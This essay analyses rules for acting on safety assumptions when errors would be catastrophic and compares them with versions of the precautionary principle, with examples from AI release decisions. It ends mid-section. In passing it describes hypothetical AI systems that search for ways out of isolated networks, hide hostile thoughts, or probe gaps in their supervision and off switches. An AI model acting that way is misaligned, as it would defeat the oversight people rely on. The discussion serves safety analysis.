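# Rules for acting on safety assumptions when an error would be disastrous, and how they differ from the precautionary principle

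## What does it mean to stake a decision on a safety assumption?

A safety assumption is a belief that must be true for an action to be safe. A city that opens a bridge assumes that the steel meets its specification. A company that has an AI system practise hacking assumes that the test environment is isolated from the internet. People act on such beliefs all the time, and when one is false, the harm is usually small enough that they can repair it and try again. A disastrous error is acting on a false safety assumption when the resulting loss is very large and nobody can undo it.

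Engineers, decision theorists and writers on AI safety have proposed several rules for taking care in such cases. One is to keep checking until no doubt remains. Another is to choose a plan that would do little harm even if the checks missed something. A third is to require more assurance the more there is to lose. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same bridge or AI system. They also differ from the better-known precautionary principle, a family of principles under which a threat of serious harm can justify protective measures before the harm is scientifically established.

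### Two errors and two kinds of ignorance

A judgement about safety can be wrong in two ways. False assurance means judging an unsafe system to be safe, which can lead to an accident. A false alarm means judging a safe system to be unsafe, which loses the system's benefits and the time and money spent on it.

With a fixed body of evidence, a developer can make fewer errors of one kind only by accepting more of the other. Refusing every release, for example, prevents false assurance but also blocks systems that are safe. Better evidence reduces both errors at once, which is why testing is worthwhile, but at some point the developer has to decide with the evidence available. How strong that evidence must be depends on how much harm each error would do, and in the cases considered here false assurance would do far more.

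Decision theorists also distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A roulette wheel involves risk, as does a valve design with ten thousand copies in service for years. An operator who has run the same closed network a thousand times can likewise estimate its failure rate. But if the operator then places in it a new AI system that searches for ways out, the old rate is of little use, because nothing previously run there was trying to get out. People can still assign a probability, and many do, but it rests on judgement rather than a track record. The distinction matters because some decision rules require a probability and others do not.

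### Three rules

In short, the advice might be that when failure would be disastrous, people should act only on beliefs that must be wholly correct, but the word "must" is a problem.

It can be an order to the believer, known as the certainty rule. Under this rule, when failure would be disastrous, a person must make sure their beliefs are wholly correct before acting on them.

It can also describe a weakness in the plan. If a plan is safe only when every belief behind it is correct, a single mistaken belief makes it unsafe. The error-tolerance rule is to avoid such plans when failure would be disastrous. Taken literally, the one-line maxim fits the certainty rule better, but much of the advice people give in its spirit is closer to error tolerance.

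Suppose a laboratory wants to run an AI system against practice targets inside a closed network. Under the certainty rule, the staff do not start until they have examined the network and know that it has no way out. Under the error-tolerance rule, they assume they have missed a way out and limit what a system that finds it could do. They keep passwords for real machines off the network and have someone watch the outgoing traffic, ready to stop the run. A laboratory can do both kinds of work, or do one very well and neglect the other.

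Under the stakes-scaled rule, the larger the possible loss, the more probable safety must be before one acts. The laboratory might accept a slight doubt about its network if the system inside is weak, but not if the system is powerful.

Let *p* be the probability that the safety assumption is false, and *L* the loss if it is false.

- The certainty rule limits *p*. It has to be zero, and one has to know that it is zero, since an overconfident person can assign zero and be wrong.
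- The error-tolerance rule limits *L*. The loss has to stay below the level that counts as a disaster, whatever *p* may be.
- The stakes-scaled rule ties the two together. One acts only if *p* ≤ *t*(*L*), where *t*(*L*) is a risk threshold, the probability of disaster above which one rejects the action, and *t* falls as *L* grows.

So the error-tolerance rule has a limited practical advantage under uncertainty, because nobody needs to estimate *p*. The claim that *L* is small still rests on other assumptions, in the laboratory's case that no password was left lying about and that the person at the switch is awake. A plan can be made to survive the failure of any one assumption, but usually the only way to survive the failure of all of them together is not to act. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to decide which errors to plan for, and that requires some judgement of probability.

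### Where the rules come from

No canonical text seems to state the maxim explicitly. The three rules are reconstructed from statements, mostly about machines, that several writers made for their own purposes.

Wiener (1960), a founder of cybernetics, disputed the view that a machine contains only what its maker put into it and that its maker can therefore always step in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that criticism is useless by then. An off switch doesn't help if nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his legs are.

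In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with stock that nobody will buy. In another, a machine trained on war games to run a push-button war wins on points, under a scoring rule that leaves out national survival. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for its users to interfere effectively, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

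Without its condition, Wiener's conclusion would be close to the certainty rule. He asks people to be sure of the machine's purpose if they give up control of it. If they can see what the machine is doing and stop it in time, they can tolerate having been wrong about its purpose, which is an early form of the error-tolerance rule. "Quite sure" is also less than certain, and it applies only to the belief about the machine's purpose, not to everything its builders think.

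Four decades later, both ideas appeared together in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design document for an AI that would stay benevolent however powerful it became. Its discussion of assumptions opens with the example of a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecaster assumes that half the expected number of people will drive across, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. They make opposite assumptions about the same quantity because they are guarding against different losses, a revenue shortfall and a collapse.

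Yudkowsky distinguishes conservative prediction from conservative design. A conservative forecaster of AI says that progress will be slow, that machines will need human help to improve themselves and that somebody can always shut them down. A conservative designer assumes that improvement takes weeks or hours, that the machine needs no help and that nobody can shut it down. The designer also assumes buggy software, an AI that could hide hostile thoughts if it had them, and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical mistakes. These assumptions don't have to be the most likely ones. A method that works under them will probably work in easier conditions too, just as a bridge built for tanks will carry a minivan.

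An AI that controls traffic puts the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians at stake, while one with vast technological powers could affect billions of people and the whole human future. Yudkowsky estimated that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second scenario deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He rejected the strict arithmetic but still concluded that preparation should follow relative stakes as well as relative probabilities, which is the stakes-scaled rule without a formula for *t*.

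One entry in Yudkowsky's lists is "Get it right the first time", which he explains as making zero *nonrecoverable* errors. Elsewhere in the document he took programmer error to be nearly certain and wanted an architecture able to recover from it, so that a mistake about what counts as good behaviour would be a small risk rather than a fatal one. Together, these passages amount to two rules: to make as many errors as possible recoverable, and to be right about the rest. He also warned that it is always possible to pick assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes insoluble.

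The bridge example also appears in arguments about whether machine-learning researchers take extreme risks seriously enough. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes the passage and complains that people confuse a forecast that sounds normal with a decision that is robust to uncertainty. A researcher may be reasonable to forecast that AI will probably have modest effects, but nobody should build as though that forecast were guaranteed. A commenter objected that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. The reply was that nobody was asking for a hedge against one-in-a-thousand events, only that people act on dangers they themselves consider about 10% likely. That is a fair answer to anyone who does hold such a probability, but it does not settle how far a designer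 should go to guard against the danger. The analogy is weak on this point because bridge engineers, unlike AI developers, can base their safety factor on a long record of loads and collapses.

Yudkowsky later moved closer to the certainty rule. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalled an argument he had made in 1997 for building a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, as soon as possible. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility drops out of an expected utility calculation (one that weights the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results). One may therefore act as if life has a meaning and let the superintelligence find out what it is. Because the argument seemed to make the possibility that life has no meaning irrelevant, he never defined "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely. He later accepted that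 vague ideas are fine while one is thinking, but said that no one should rely on them when acting: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." Even the best available understanding is not enough if it is interim, because a good excuse for not knowing about a danger does not protect anyone from it.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a companion essay, Vladimir Nesov defended launching a powerful AI only once it is known to be friendly, since there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Another commenter, Alex U, asked whether this reasoning would delay every technology until somebody had proved it 100% safe. Such proof is virtually impossible, on this objection, because even the water-wheel has some non-zero chance of leading to our downfall. The objection seems decisive against the certainty rule, taken literally, because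 *p* is never zero for anything anyone builds. The stakes-scaled rule avoids the objection so long as its threshold is above zero, because a water-wheel can pass a very strict test. The error-tolerance rule avoids it only if its users may set aside far-fetched errors.

A more modest statement is the capability caution principle, one of the Asilomar AI Principles published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It holds that, since there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Anders Sandberg's blog post *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* generalises this warning about a single assumption, advising people to design for the most awkward possibility rather than the most reassuring one. For example, a cipher designer should expect an opponent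 with more brains and more computers, and someone testing a new explosive should stand as far away as possible.

Which assumption is awkward depends on what the plan uses it for. Sandberg noted that the Asilomar principle applies in both directions, since it doesn't justify assuming that AI will be brilliant either. Suppose a developer wants one AI system to monitor another. The awkward assumptions are that the monitored system is very clever and that this kind of cleverness is hard to achieve in the monitor. No single pessimistic forecast covers both, so a designer has to check, for each belief the plan relies on, which direction of error would do harm.

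Sandberg described this as an approach based on potential loss rather than probability, and he put the burden of proof on whichever belief would be dangerous if mistaken. He still accepted that rational people may ignore some risks if they have good reasons to think them unlikely enough, but he did not count ignorance as a good reason. He added that combining uncertain factors tends to make extreme results more likely, however carefully one describes each factor.

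*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes several reasons to plan for a bad case even if it is improbable, which people tend to confuse with one another. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.) One is that if an intelligent opponent is searching a plan for flaws, it will find even a rare one. Another comes from cryptography, where people assume that every line has an eavesdropper because a method that works under that assumption will also work when nobody is listening. A third is that many separate mishaps are sometimes worth preventing even though each is unlikely.

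The essay also acknowledges confusing two cases. A training process that produces AI systems isn't trying to defeat anyone's precautions, so if half of the systems it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. The frequency of bad systems matters in that case. But once a hostile system exists and starts looking for gaps in its supervision, the frequency of gaps is a poor guide to the risk. In the notation above, *p* can jump when the thing the assumption is about begins to work against it. A laboratory may have evidence that its network has no way out that anyone will stumble on, but not for the far stronger claim that it has none that a determined intruder will find.

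Of these writers, Worley asked most directly how many assumptions a safety plan should contain and how to pick them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) concerns research on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He argued that outcomes will cluster around great success and existential catastrophe, with little in between. Dropping a research programme that would have worked does comparatively little harm, whereas trusting one that fails does astronomical harm. Worley called the trusting error a "false positive", because the positive verdict is "this will work"; it is the same thing as false assurance. He concluded that researchers should accept more false alarms to have fewer false assurances.

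Worley's first recommendation was to make fewer assumptions. If a plan is safe only when all of its assumptions hold, and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is the product of their probabilities. Ten assumptions with a 99% chance each give about a 90% chance that all hold, and five give about 95%. (These figures are illustrative and are not Worley's.) To reach 99% overall, a plan with ten assumptions needs each to be about 99.9% probable. This simple multiplication doesn't work for assumptions that tend to fail together, and it leaves out implicit assumptions that nobody wrote down.

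Some assumptions cannot be eliminated, however. Worley appealed to an old problem in the theory of knowledge, that nothing can be known reliably unless something else is known reliably first. Every chain of reasoning therefore starts from claims that have not been reliably established, and for a few of them we cannot adequately judge even how likely they are. If he is right, nobody can fully satisfy the certainty rule. He proposed choosing such assumptions by supposing each candidate false in turn, working out what would follow, and adopting the one whose failure would least increase the chance of false assurance.

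Worley tried the test on the question of whether moral facts exist. Suppose an AI is built to believe that they do, in a world where they do not, and it settles on the Golden Rule. Alice wants cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob feels the same about pie. The AI reasons that people must want for themselves what they want for others, so it concludes that Alice does not really want cake and Bob does not really want pie. This leaves both worse off than if it had never looked for moral facts. In Worley's telling, an AI built to deny moral facts in a world that contains them does less damage, because people's preferences partly reflect those facts anyway. An AI that leaves the question open and can revise its view does best. The example is a toy, and one could tell the stories differently, but the method is useful because it compares assumptions by the harm they do when false and needs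 no probability for them. In this respect it resembles maximin, the formal rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Worley's case depends on false alarms doing little harm, a large assumption that he did not put through the test.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders offers a test for when the rules apply. A decision counts as high-risk once someone can reasonably argue that one of the available choices carries a chance of disaster, up to human extinction. This is a low bar, since the argument need only be reasonable, not right. Some of the principles Saunders looks for are error-tolerant, meaning that they "limit the downsides if you're wrong". He likens the approach to rule consequentialism, in which one asks what rules would be good for people in a similar situation to adopt instead of taking whichever action looks best at the time. This is attractive because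 people who are badly wrong about safety feel much like people who are right, so an instruction to do whatever seems best would let both go ahead.

### An example with numbers

A developer has built a powerful AI system and can choose full release to everyone, limited release to a small group under close watch, or holding it back entirely. The safety assumption is that the system will not cause serious harm in use, and for simplicity it is either true or false.

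| Option | Value if the system is safe | Value if the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +1 | −10,000 |
| Limited release | +0.3 | −100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. Limited release keeps 30% of the benefit and 1% of the loss, assuming that watchful operators can catch most of the harm before it spreads. The zeros in the bottom row are right only if nothing bad happens while the developer waits, which may well be false.

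Under the certainty rule, the developer may not choose full release until the system is known to be safe. A 99.999% probability of safety is not enough. If a loss of 100 also counts as a disaster, the rule also forbids limited release until then, so the developer can only hold back.

The error-tolerance rule excludes full release, however strong the evidence, because full release is safe only if the assumption is true. Whether the rule allows limited release depends on how large a loss counts as recoverable. If losses up to 1,000 are bad but recoverable, the developer may go ahead with limited release at any value of *p*.

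The stakes-scaled rule requires a probability and a way to set the threshold, such as expected utility. If the system has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, full release is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9. Limited release is worth 0.999 × 0.3 − 0.001 × 100, or about +0.2, so it beats both alternatives. If the chance is one in 100,000, full release is worth about +0.9 and limited release about +0.3, so a developer who maximises expected utility releases the system to everyone, although the other two rules still forbid it.

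The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. If the chance that the system is unsafe is one in two, limited release is worth about −50, and no stakes-scaled rule of this kind would allow it. Yet the error-tolerance rule, with its line at 1,000, doesn't rule it out, because that rule screens out only plans that could end in disaster. A developer who also wants to avoid plans that are terrible but not disastrous needs some further reason to reject this one.

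## How do these rules differ from the precautionary principle?

The three rules guide someone who wants to act and believes that it is safe. The precautionary principle arose from a different situation, in which people suspect that an existing activity causes harm but haven't proved it. In the 1970s, German lawmakers responded to dying forests and polluted seas by restricting substances whose effects were still in doubt. They called the idea *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which translates as "precautionary principle". Asbestos is a standard example of what they wanted to avoid. Regulators disregarded the possible harm before anyone had established the link to lung disease, and in such cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

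### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is probably the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Under it, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

Read strictly, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only bars governments from delaying action because scientists are not yet sure. A government may still leave a suspected pollutant alone because the remedy would cost more than it is worth. Some philosophers therefore call this version an argumentative principle, since it limits the reasons people may give for a decision but does not determine the decision.

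The Wingspread statement is more demanding. It came from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Wingspread conference centre in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text, which says that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The statement also requires an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action.

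The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a long document that resembles a manual for officials. It was partly meant to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harm, evaluated the available science and found that the science can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Even then they may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research or warn the public.

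If officials regulate, the measure must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with their measures in similar cases. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, give health more weight than money, and revise the measure as the science improves. The Commission rejected zero risk as an aim because it rarely exists, but accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. It also told officials to take account of a minority scientific view if the people who hold it are credible.

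The Commission did not adopt Wingspread's general rule on the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. For most other products, consumers have to show the danger, and officials may shift the burden to the producer only case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts agree the principle by itself calls for neither bans nor a reversed burden of proof.

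### Weak and strong versions

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all these formulations have the same three parts: a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it must be), and a remedy (what to do if both conditions hold). Under Principle 15, the damage must be serious or irreversible, the evidence may fall short of full certainty (with no minimum stated), and the remedy is a cost-effective measure. Wingspread has a looser damage condition and a remedy with no mention of cost.

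A version of the precautionary principle is stronger when less damage or less evidence triggers it, or when its remedy is more drastic. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives two examples that differ in evidence and remedy. One is to ban an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. The other is to find a substitute, if feasible, when there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm. The ban could apply to nearly anything, while the substitution rule would apply to far fewer activities and require less of the people engaged in them.

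Critics say that weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions forbid every option, including regulation. Steel disagrees that the weak version is trivial. He calls it a meta-principle, under which uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. It does not determine whether a regulator should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, but it rules out decision methods that delay action whenever the science is unsettled, such as requiring a complete cost-benefit analysis before doing anything.

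For the strong version, Steel relies on proportionality, the idea that the precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Many official texts mention proportionality, but Steel divides it into two requirements.

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency requirement, the less costly is preferable.

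Suppose a regulator wants to ban a pesticide because some evidence suggests that it kills bees, but farmers would switch to another pesticide with equally suggestive evidence against it. A version of the precautionary principle that requires only "some evidence" of harm would support the ban but also count against the switch. The regulator must either demand better evidence, until the principle counts against only one of the products, or look for a different remedy. Steel's procedure is to pick a safety target, define harm as missing it, and use the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. His own example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle cannot justify a preemptive war if no version of it can consistently recommend one.

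The economist Alan Randall makes the three parts adjustable in a similar way. If evidence stronger than *E* indicates a threat more serious than *T*, people should use a remedy more potent than *R*. He sets lower standards for evidence and threat when the remedy, such as a trial restriction, is likely to produce further evidence. Other writers hold that the probability of a harm matters less as its severity grows, and that for the gravest harms, scientific plausibility is almost enough to justify precautions.

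Randall's principle resembles the stakes-scaled rule, but the two start from different defaults. If nobody has studied a new technology, Randall's principle does not apply, because there is no evidence of a threat. The stakes-scaled rule does apply if the technology could conceivably cause a disaster, because nobody has shown that it is likely enough to be safe. A developer who runs no tests would therefore find Randall's principle easier to satisfy than the stakes-scaled rule.

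### Catastrophes and lost benefits

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case that strong precaution is incoherent, but he wanted to keep some of it for the worst risks. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes him describing the most difficult cases as those where the activity has significant benefits, the bad outcome is catastrophic, and its probability is hard or impossible to specify.

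Sunstein proposed an anti-catastrophe principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators take special care to rule out the worst outcome, but they still have to consider what the precautions cost and whether they could cause another catastrophe. In Manson's terms, the principle combines a very strict damage condition with a very loose knowledge condition. Stephen Gardiner's similar version applies maximin under restrictive conditions.

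The anti-catastrophe principle is the version of the precautionary principle closest to the three rules, because both concern catastrophic losses. But it is meant for regulators choosing among policies, and it does not address how a policy that looks safe could fail.

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, rejected the precautionary principle and proposed the proactionary principle instead. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. Under this principle, people should assess risks from the available science rather than popular fear, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and keep any measure proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. More's principle is further from the Wingspread statement than from the stakes-scaled rule. Because it allows measures in proportion to the harm, someone could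 accept all of More's considerations and still conclude that a technology with a small chance of killing everyone should wait. However, More would not make innovators wait just because the risk is unknown.

### The principle and the three rules compared

| | Precautionary principle | Certainty rule | Error-tolerance rule | Stakes-scaled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A suspected harm, usually with some scientific support | A plan whose failure would be disastrous | A plan whose failure would be disastrous | Any plan with something to lose, more strictly as the loss grows |
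| What it judges | The activity | The beliefs behind the plan | The plan's dependence on those beliefs | The probability of those beliefs, given the possible loss |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The proponent under Wingspread; decided case by case under the Commission; unassigned in Rio | Whoever wants to act | Whoever wants to act, but only about the size of the loss | Whoever wants to act, up to a set threshold |
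| What it demands | A protective measure, from research to a ban | No action until one knows the beliefs are correct | A plan that avoids disaster even if the beliefs are wrong | Enough assurance for the stakes |
| Whether it weighs costs | Yes in Rio and the Commission's version; no in the strongest versions | No | Only in deciding what counts as a disaster | Yes, if the threshold comes from expected utility |

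The burden of proof causes the most confusion between the precautionary principle and the certainty rule. Wingspread seems to require the proponent to prove an activity harmless, and the convening network's own announcement encourages this reading by saying the proponent must "vouch for its harmlessness". Critics object that this demand would halt progress, as they do with the certainty rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception to read the principle this way. On the more sensible reading, the proponent has to show to some standard that the activity is safe, where previously its opponents had to show to some standard that it was dangerous. That is closer to the stakes-scaled rule than to the certainty rule, though Wingspread does not specify the standard or make it rise with the stakes.

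Shifting the burden of proof also changes what people find out. A company has a reason to avoid studying its own product if the product is presumed safe until proven otherwise, but a reason to do the research if it must show safety before it can sell. The certainty and stakes-scaled rules also encourage this research if someone enforces them. The error-tolerance rule gives a weaker incentive to study the danger and a stronger one to study the safeguards.

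Some regulators have practised error tolerance for decades without calling it the precautionary principle. To set a safe dose of a chemical for humans, toxicologists take a level of exposure that was acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100. They do this so that the limit will still protect people if the comparison between humans and animals is badly off, not because they believe humans are 100 times as sensitive. The European Commission classified such margins as a "prudential approach" that belongs to the scientific assessment of risk, and warned against confusing it with the precautionary principle, which belongs to the decision about what to do. By that classification, a good part of what the error-tolerance rule recommends falls outside the precautionary principle.

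### A precaution that needs a correct theory

The difference matters most when the precaution itself rests on an assumption. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. One group of scientists believes that adding large amounts of iron acetate will save the lake and that nothing else will. A second group expects the lake to recover anyway, and a third expects it to die whatever anyone does. Iron acetate would harm land animals that drink from the lake. In this example, the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

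The table adds a third option to Hansson's two, with invented figures. Keeping a breeding stock of the lake's species in another lake would cost 2 and reduce the loss from 12 to 5 if the original lake dies.

| Option | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Keep a breeding stock | −7 | −2 | −7 |

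Under a simple precautionary test, people facing a threat of serious and perhaps irreversible damage should act without waiting for scientists to agree, provided the measure's side effects are less bad than the damage. Adding iron passes this test.

If any loss greater than 10 counts as a disaster, adding iron fails the error-tolerance rule. It avoids disaster if the first or second group is right, although the iron is unnecessary if the second is. If the third group is right, the lake dies and the animals suffer as well. The iron saves the lake only if one untested theory is correct. Doing nothing also fails the rule. The breeding stock passes because its worst result is −7. It is also a precaution, so it would pass the simple test, but that test gives no reason to prefer it to the iron.

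Steel's requirements do better than the simple test, but for a different reason than the error-tolerance rule. Iron can pass the consistency requirement if the damage condition is the loss of a lake, because its side effects are less serious than that. The efficiency requirement then favours the breeding stock, which costs 2 rather than 5. If somebody found a form of iron that was cheap and harmless to animals, the efficiency requirement would favour iron instead. It would still fail the error-tolerance rule, because if the third group is right, the lake dies and nobody has kept its species alive.

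The stakes-scaled rule could favour adding iron even at the original cost. Suppose the first group has an 80% chance of being right and each of the others 10%. The expected utilities are then −6.2 for adding iron, −6.5 for the breeding stock and −10.8 for doing nothing. Someone who maximises expected utility would add the iron and accept a 10% chance of the worst result in the table. Under the certainty rule, nobody adds iron until they know the first group is right, and if it is, the lake may die before they find out.

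Writers on precaution disagree even about Hansson's original two options, adding iron to the lake or doing nothing. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he would leave the lake alone. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend a rival reading, would minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between the outcome one gets and the best outcome one could have got. That gap is at most 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so they would add the iron.

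### Is precaution incoherent?

A more technical objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a single version of the principle. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argued that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He listed conditions that a rational decision rule should meet and proved in two theorems that the principle cannot meet them. Informally, the argument has these premises:

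- **Precaution:** if one option is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, one should prefer the less dangerous option.
- **Total ordering:** a rational person can rank all the options without gaps or contradictions.
- **Dominance:** if one option turns out at least as well as another in every circumstance, one should not prefer the other.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if the ordinary, non-fatal results of an option get worse, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the difference.

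Two medicines for a rash illustrate the conflict. One clears the rash completely and kills two patients in a million. The other clears only half of it. By the Archimedean condition, there must be some lower death rate, say one in a million, at which the weaker medicine is exactly as good as the stronger one. But by the precaution premise, the weaker medicine is then better because it is less likely to kill. In a consistent ranking, it cannot be both. Dominance supports the argument by keeping the ranking tied to how the options turn out.

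So we must reject at least one premise, and Peterson rejected precaution as a rule for choosing actions. In later work, however, he defended it as a rule about beliefs, under which decision-makers should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect human health, even if these are less likely to be true. This is nearly the opposite of the certainty rule, which aims only at truth.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replied that Peterson had not shown that the precautionary principle is incoherent. Boyer-Kassem argued that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that the Archimedean condition fails if some values are incommensurable, and that the precaution premise is a poor formulation of the principle.

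Each complaint has some force. The principle is meant for cases where people may not be able to tell which option is more likely to end in disaster, but Peterson's premise assumes that they can. Someone may also hold that no amount of relief from a rash is comparable with a death. And the Rio and Wingspread texts concern measures against a threat and do not require anyone to rank every pair of options by how likely they are to kill someone. Peterson later accepted that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with the principle. Boyer-Kassem took this to settle the matter, since a person who accepts precaution need not accept the condition and so does not contradict herself.

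Whether the precautionary principle is coherent is not quite settled. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, a later reply to Boyer-Kassem, drops the requirement that a person can rank everything, weakens the Archimedean condition in several ways, and still derives impossibility results. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved further results for two other formulations of the principle. He concluded that the principle is difficult to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, and that what follows from this depends on one's prior commitments.

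The main issue seems to be whether to accept the Archimedean condition. People who drive to a restaurant accept a slightly higher chance of dying for a better dinner, so the condition is hard to reject for everyday risks. It is easier to reject when a whole city or species could be destroyed, but anyone who rejects it there needs to explain where ordinary trade-offs stop.

The certainty rule has a severe form of the same problem. It accepts no chance of disaster above zero, so reducing that chance without eliminating it can't compensate for anything. If Peterson's conditions are right, the rule is unreasonable.

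The error-tolerance rule does not contain Peterson's precaution premise, because it does not compare options by how likely they are to end in disaster. But no benefit can justify exceeding its limit on losses, so it also violates the Archimedean condition. Its users can reply, as Boyer-Kassem did for the precautionary principle, that they never accepted that condition. They can also use the rule to draw up a shortlist, then weigh the remaining options as they like. The conflict is then less visible but still there, because anyone who accepts trade-offs in every other case has to explain why the rule excludes some options regardless of their benefits.

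The stakes-scaled rule is unaffected if the threshold comes from expected utility, because a large enough benefit can then justify any increase in risk. If the threshold is a fixed limit, such as one in a million, no benefit can justify exceeding it, so the Archimedean condition fails at the limit. Regulators who prefer fixed limits for practical reasons may consider this a minor drawback.

Peterson himself had proposed a precautionary rule in 2003 that overlaps substantially with these rules. It excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. An option can pass either because its probability of a disastrous outcome is zero, as the certainty rule requires, or because its worst outcome is above that level, as the error-tolerance rule requires. Peterson's rule treats these as equally good, although only the second protects a developer who is wrong about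 the probability.

### The principle applied to AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and hold that it now applies to existential risks as well as environmental ones. They connect it with the human right to life, which in their view obliges governments to actively protect people. They conclude that, because extinction would be irreversible, scientific disagreement about its probability cannot excuse a failure to regulate.

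The argument needs only a very weak knowledge condition. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely, only that the risk is unclear and cannot be dismissed. The legal premise is easier to challenge. The Commission called precaution a full-fledged principle of international law in 2000, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours are still disputed. The United States has opposed the word "principle" in negotiations over international declarations because a principle of law can bind courts. The Rio text refers to a precautionary "approach".

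Ethics Unwrapped reached a much less hopeful conclusion in a post written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prominent AI model in early 2025. According to the post, AI surely meets the damage condition but may not meet the knowledge condition, because experts disagree so widely. Even if it meets both, the principle does not help people weigh AI's dangers against the benefits society would lose by slowing it down, such as faster vaccine development.

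So expert disagreement counts for precaution in one argument and against it in the other. The Commission's guidelines favour Druzin and colleagues here, if they carry over from health and the environment to AI, because a credible minority view is enough for officials to take the threat into account. But the post has a point about choosing a response. Showing that governments must do something about AI does not determine what they should do, and the Commission's own list of acceptable responses runs from a research grant to a total ban.

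According to Druzin and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction or of a system escaping human control. It does require mechanisms for safely deactivating a system if necessary, though they consider it debatable how well such measures would work in practice. An off switch is a reasonable precaution against an unproven danger, so a law that requires one would pass a simple precautionary test. But the switch protects people only if it works and somebody realises in time that they need to use it, which is the condition Wiener doubted in 1960. To satisfy the error-tolerance rule, lawmakers would also have to limit what a system could do if nobody managed to turn it off.

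## How sure must one be that a system is safe before releasing it?

Before releasing a system, a developer has to decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough. Philosophers of science met the same problem when they argued about whether scientists can do their work without making moral judgements.

### The cost of being wrong

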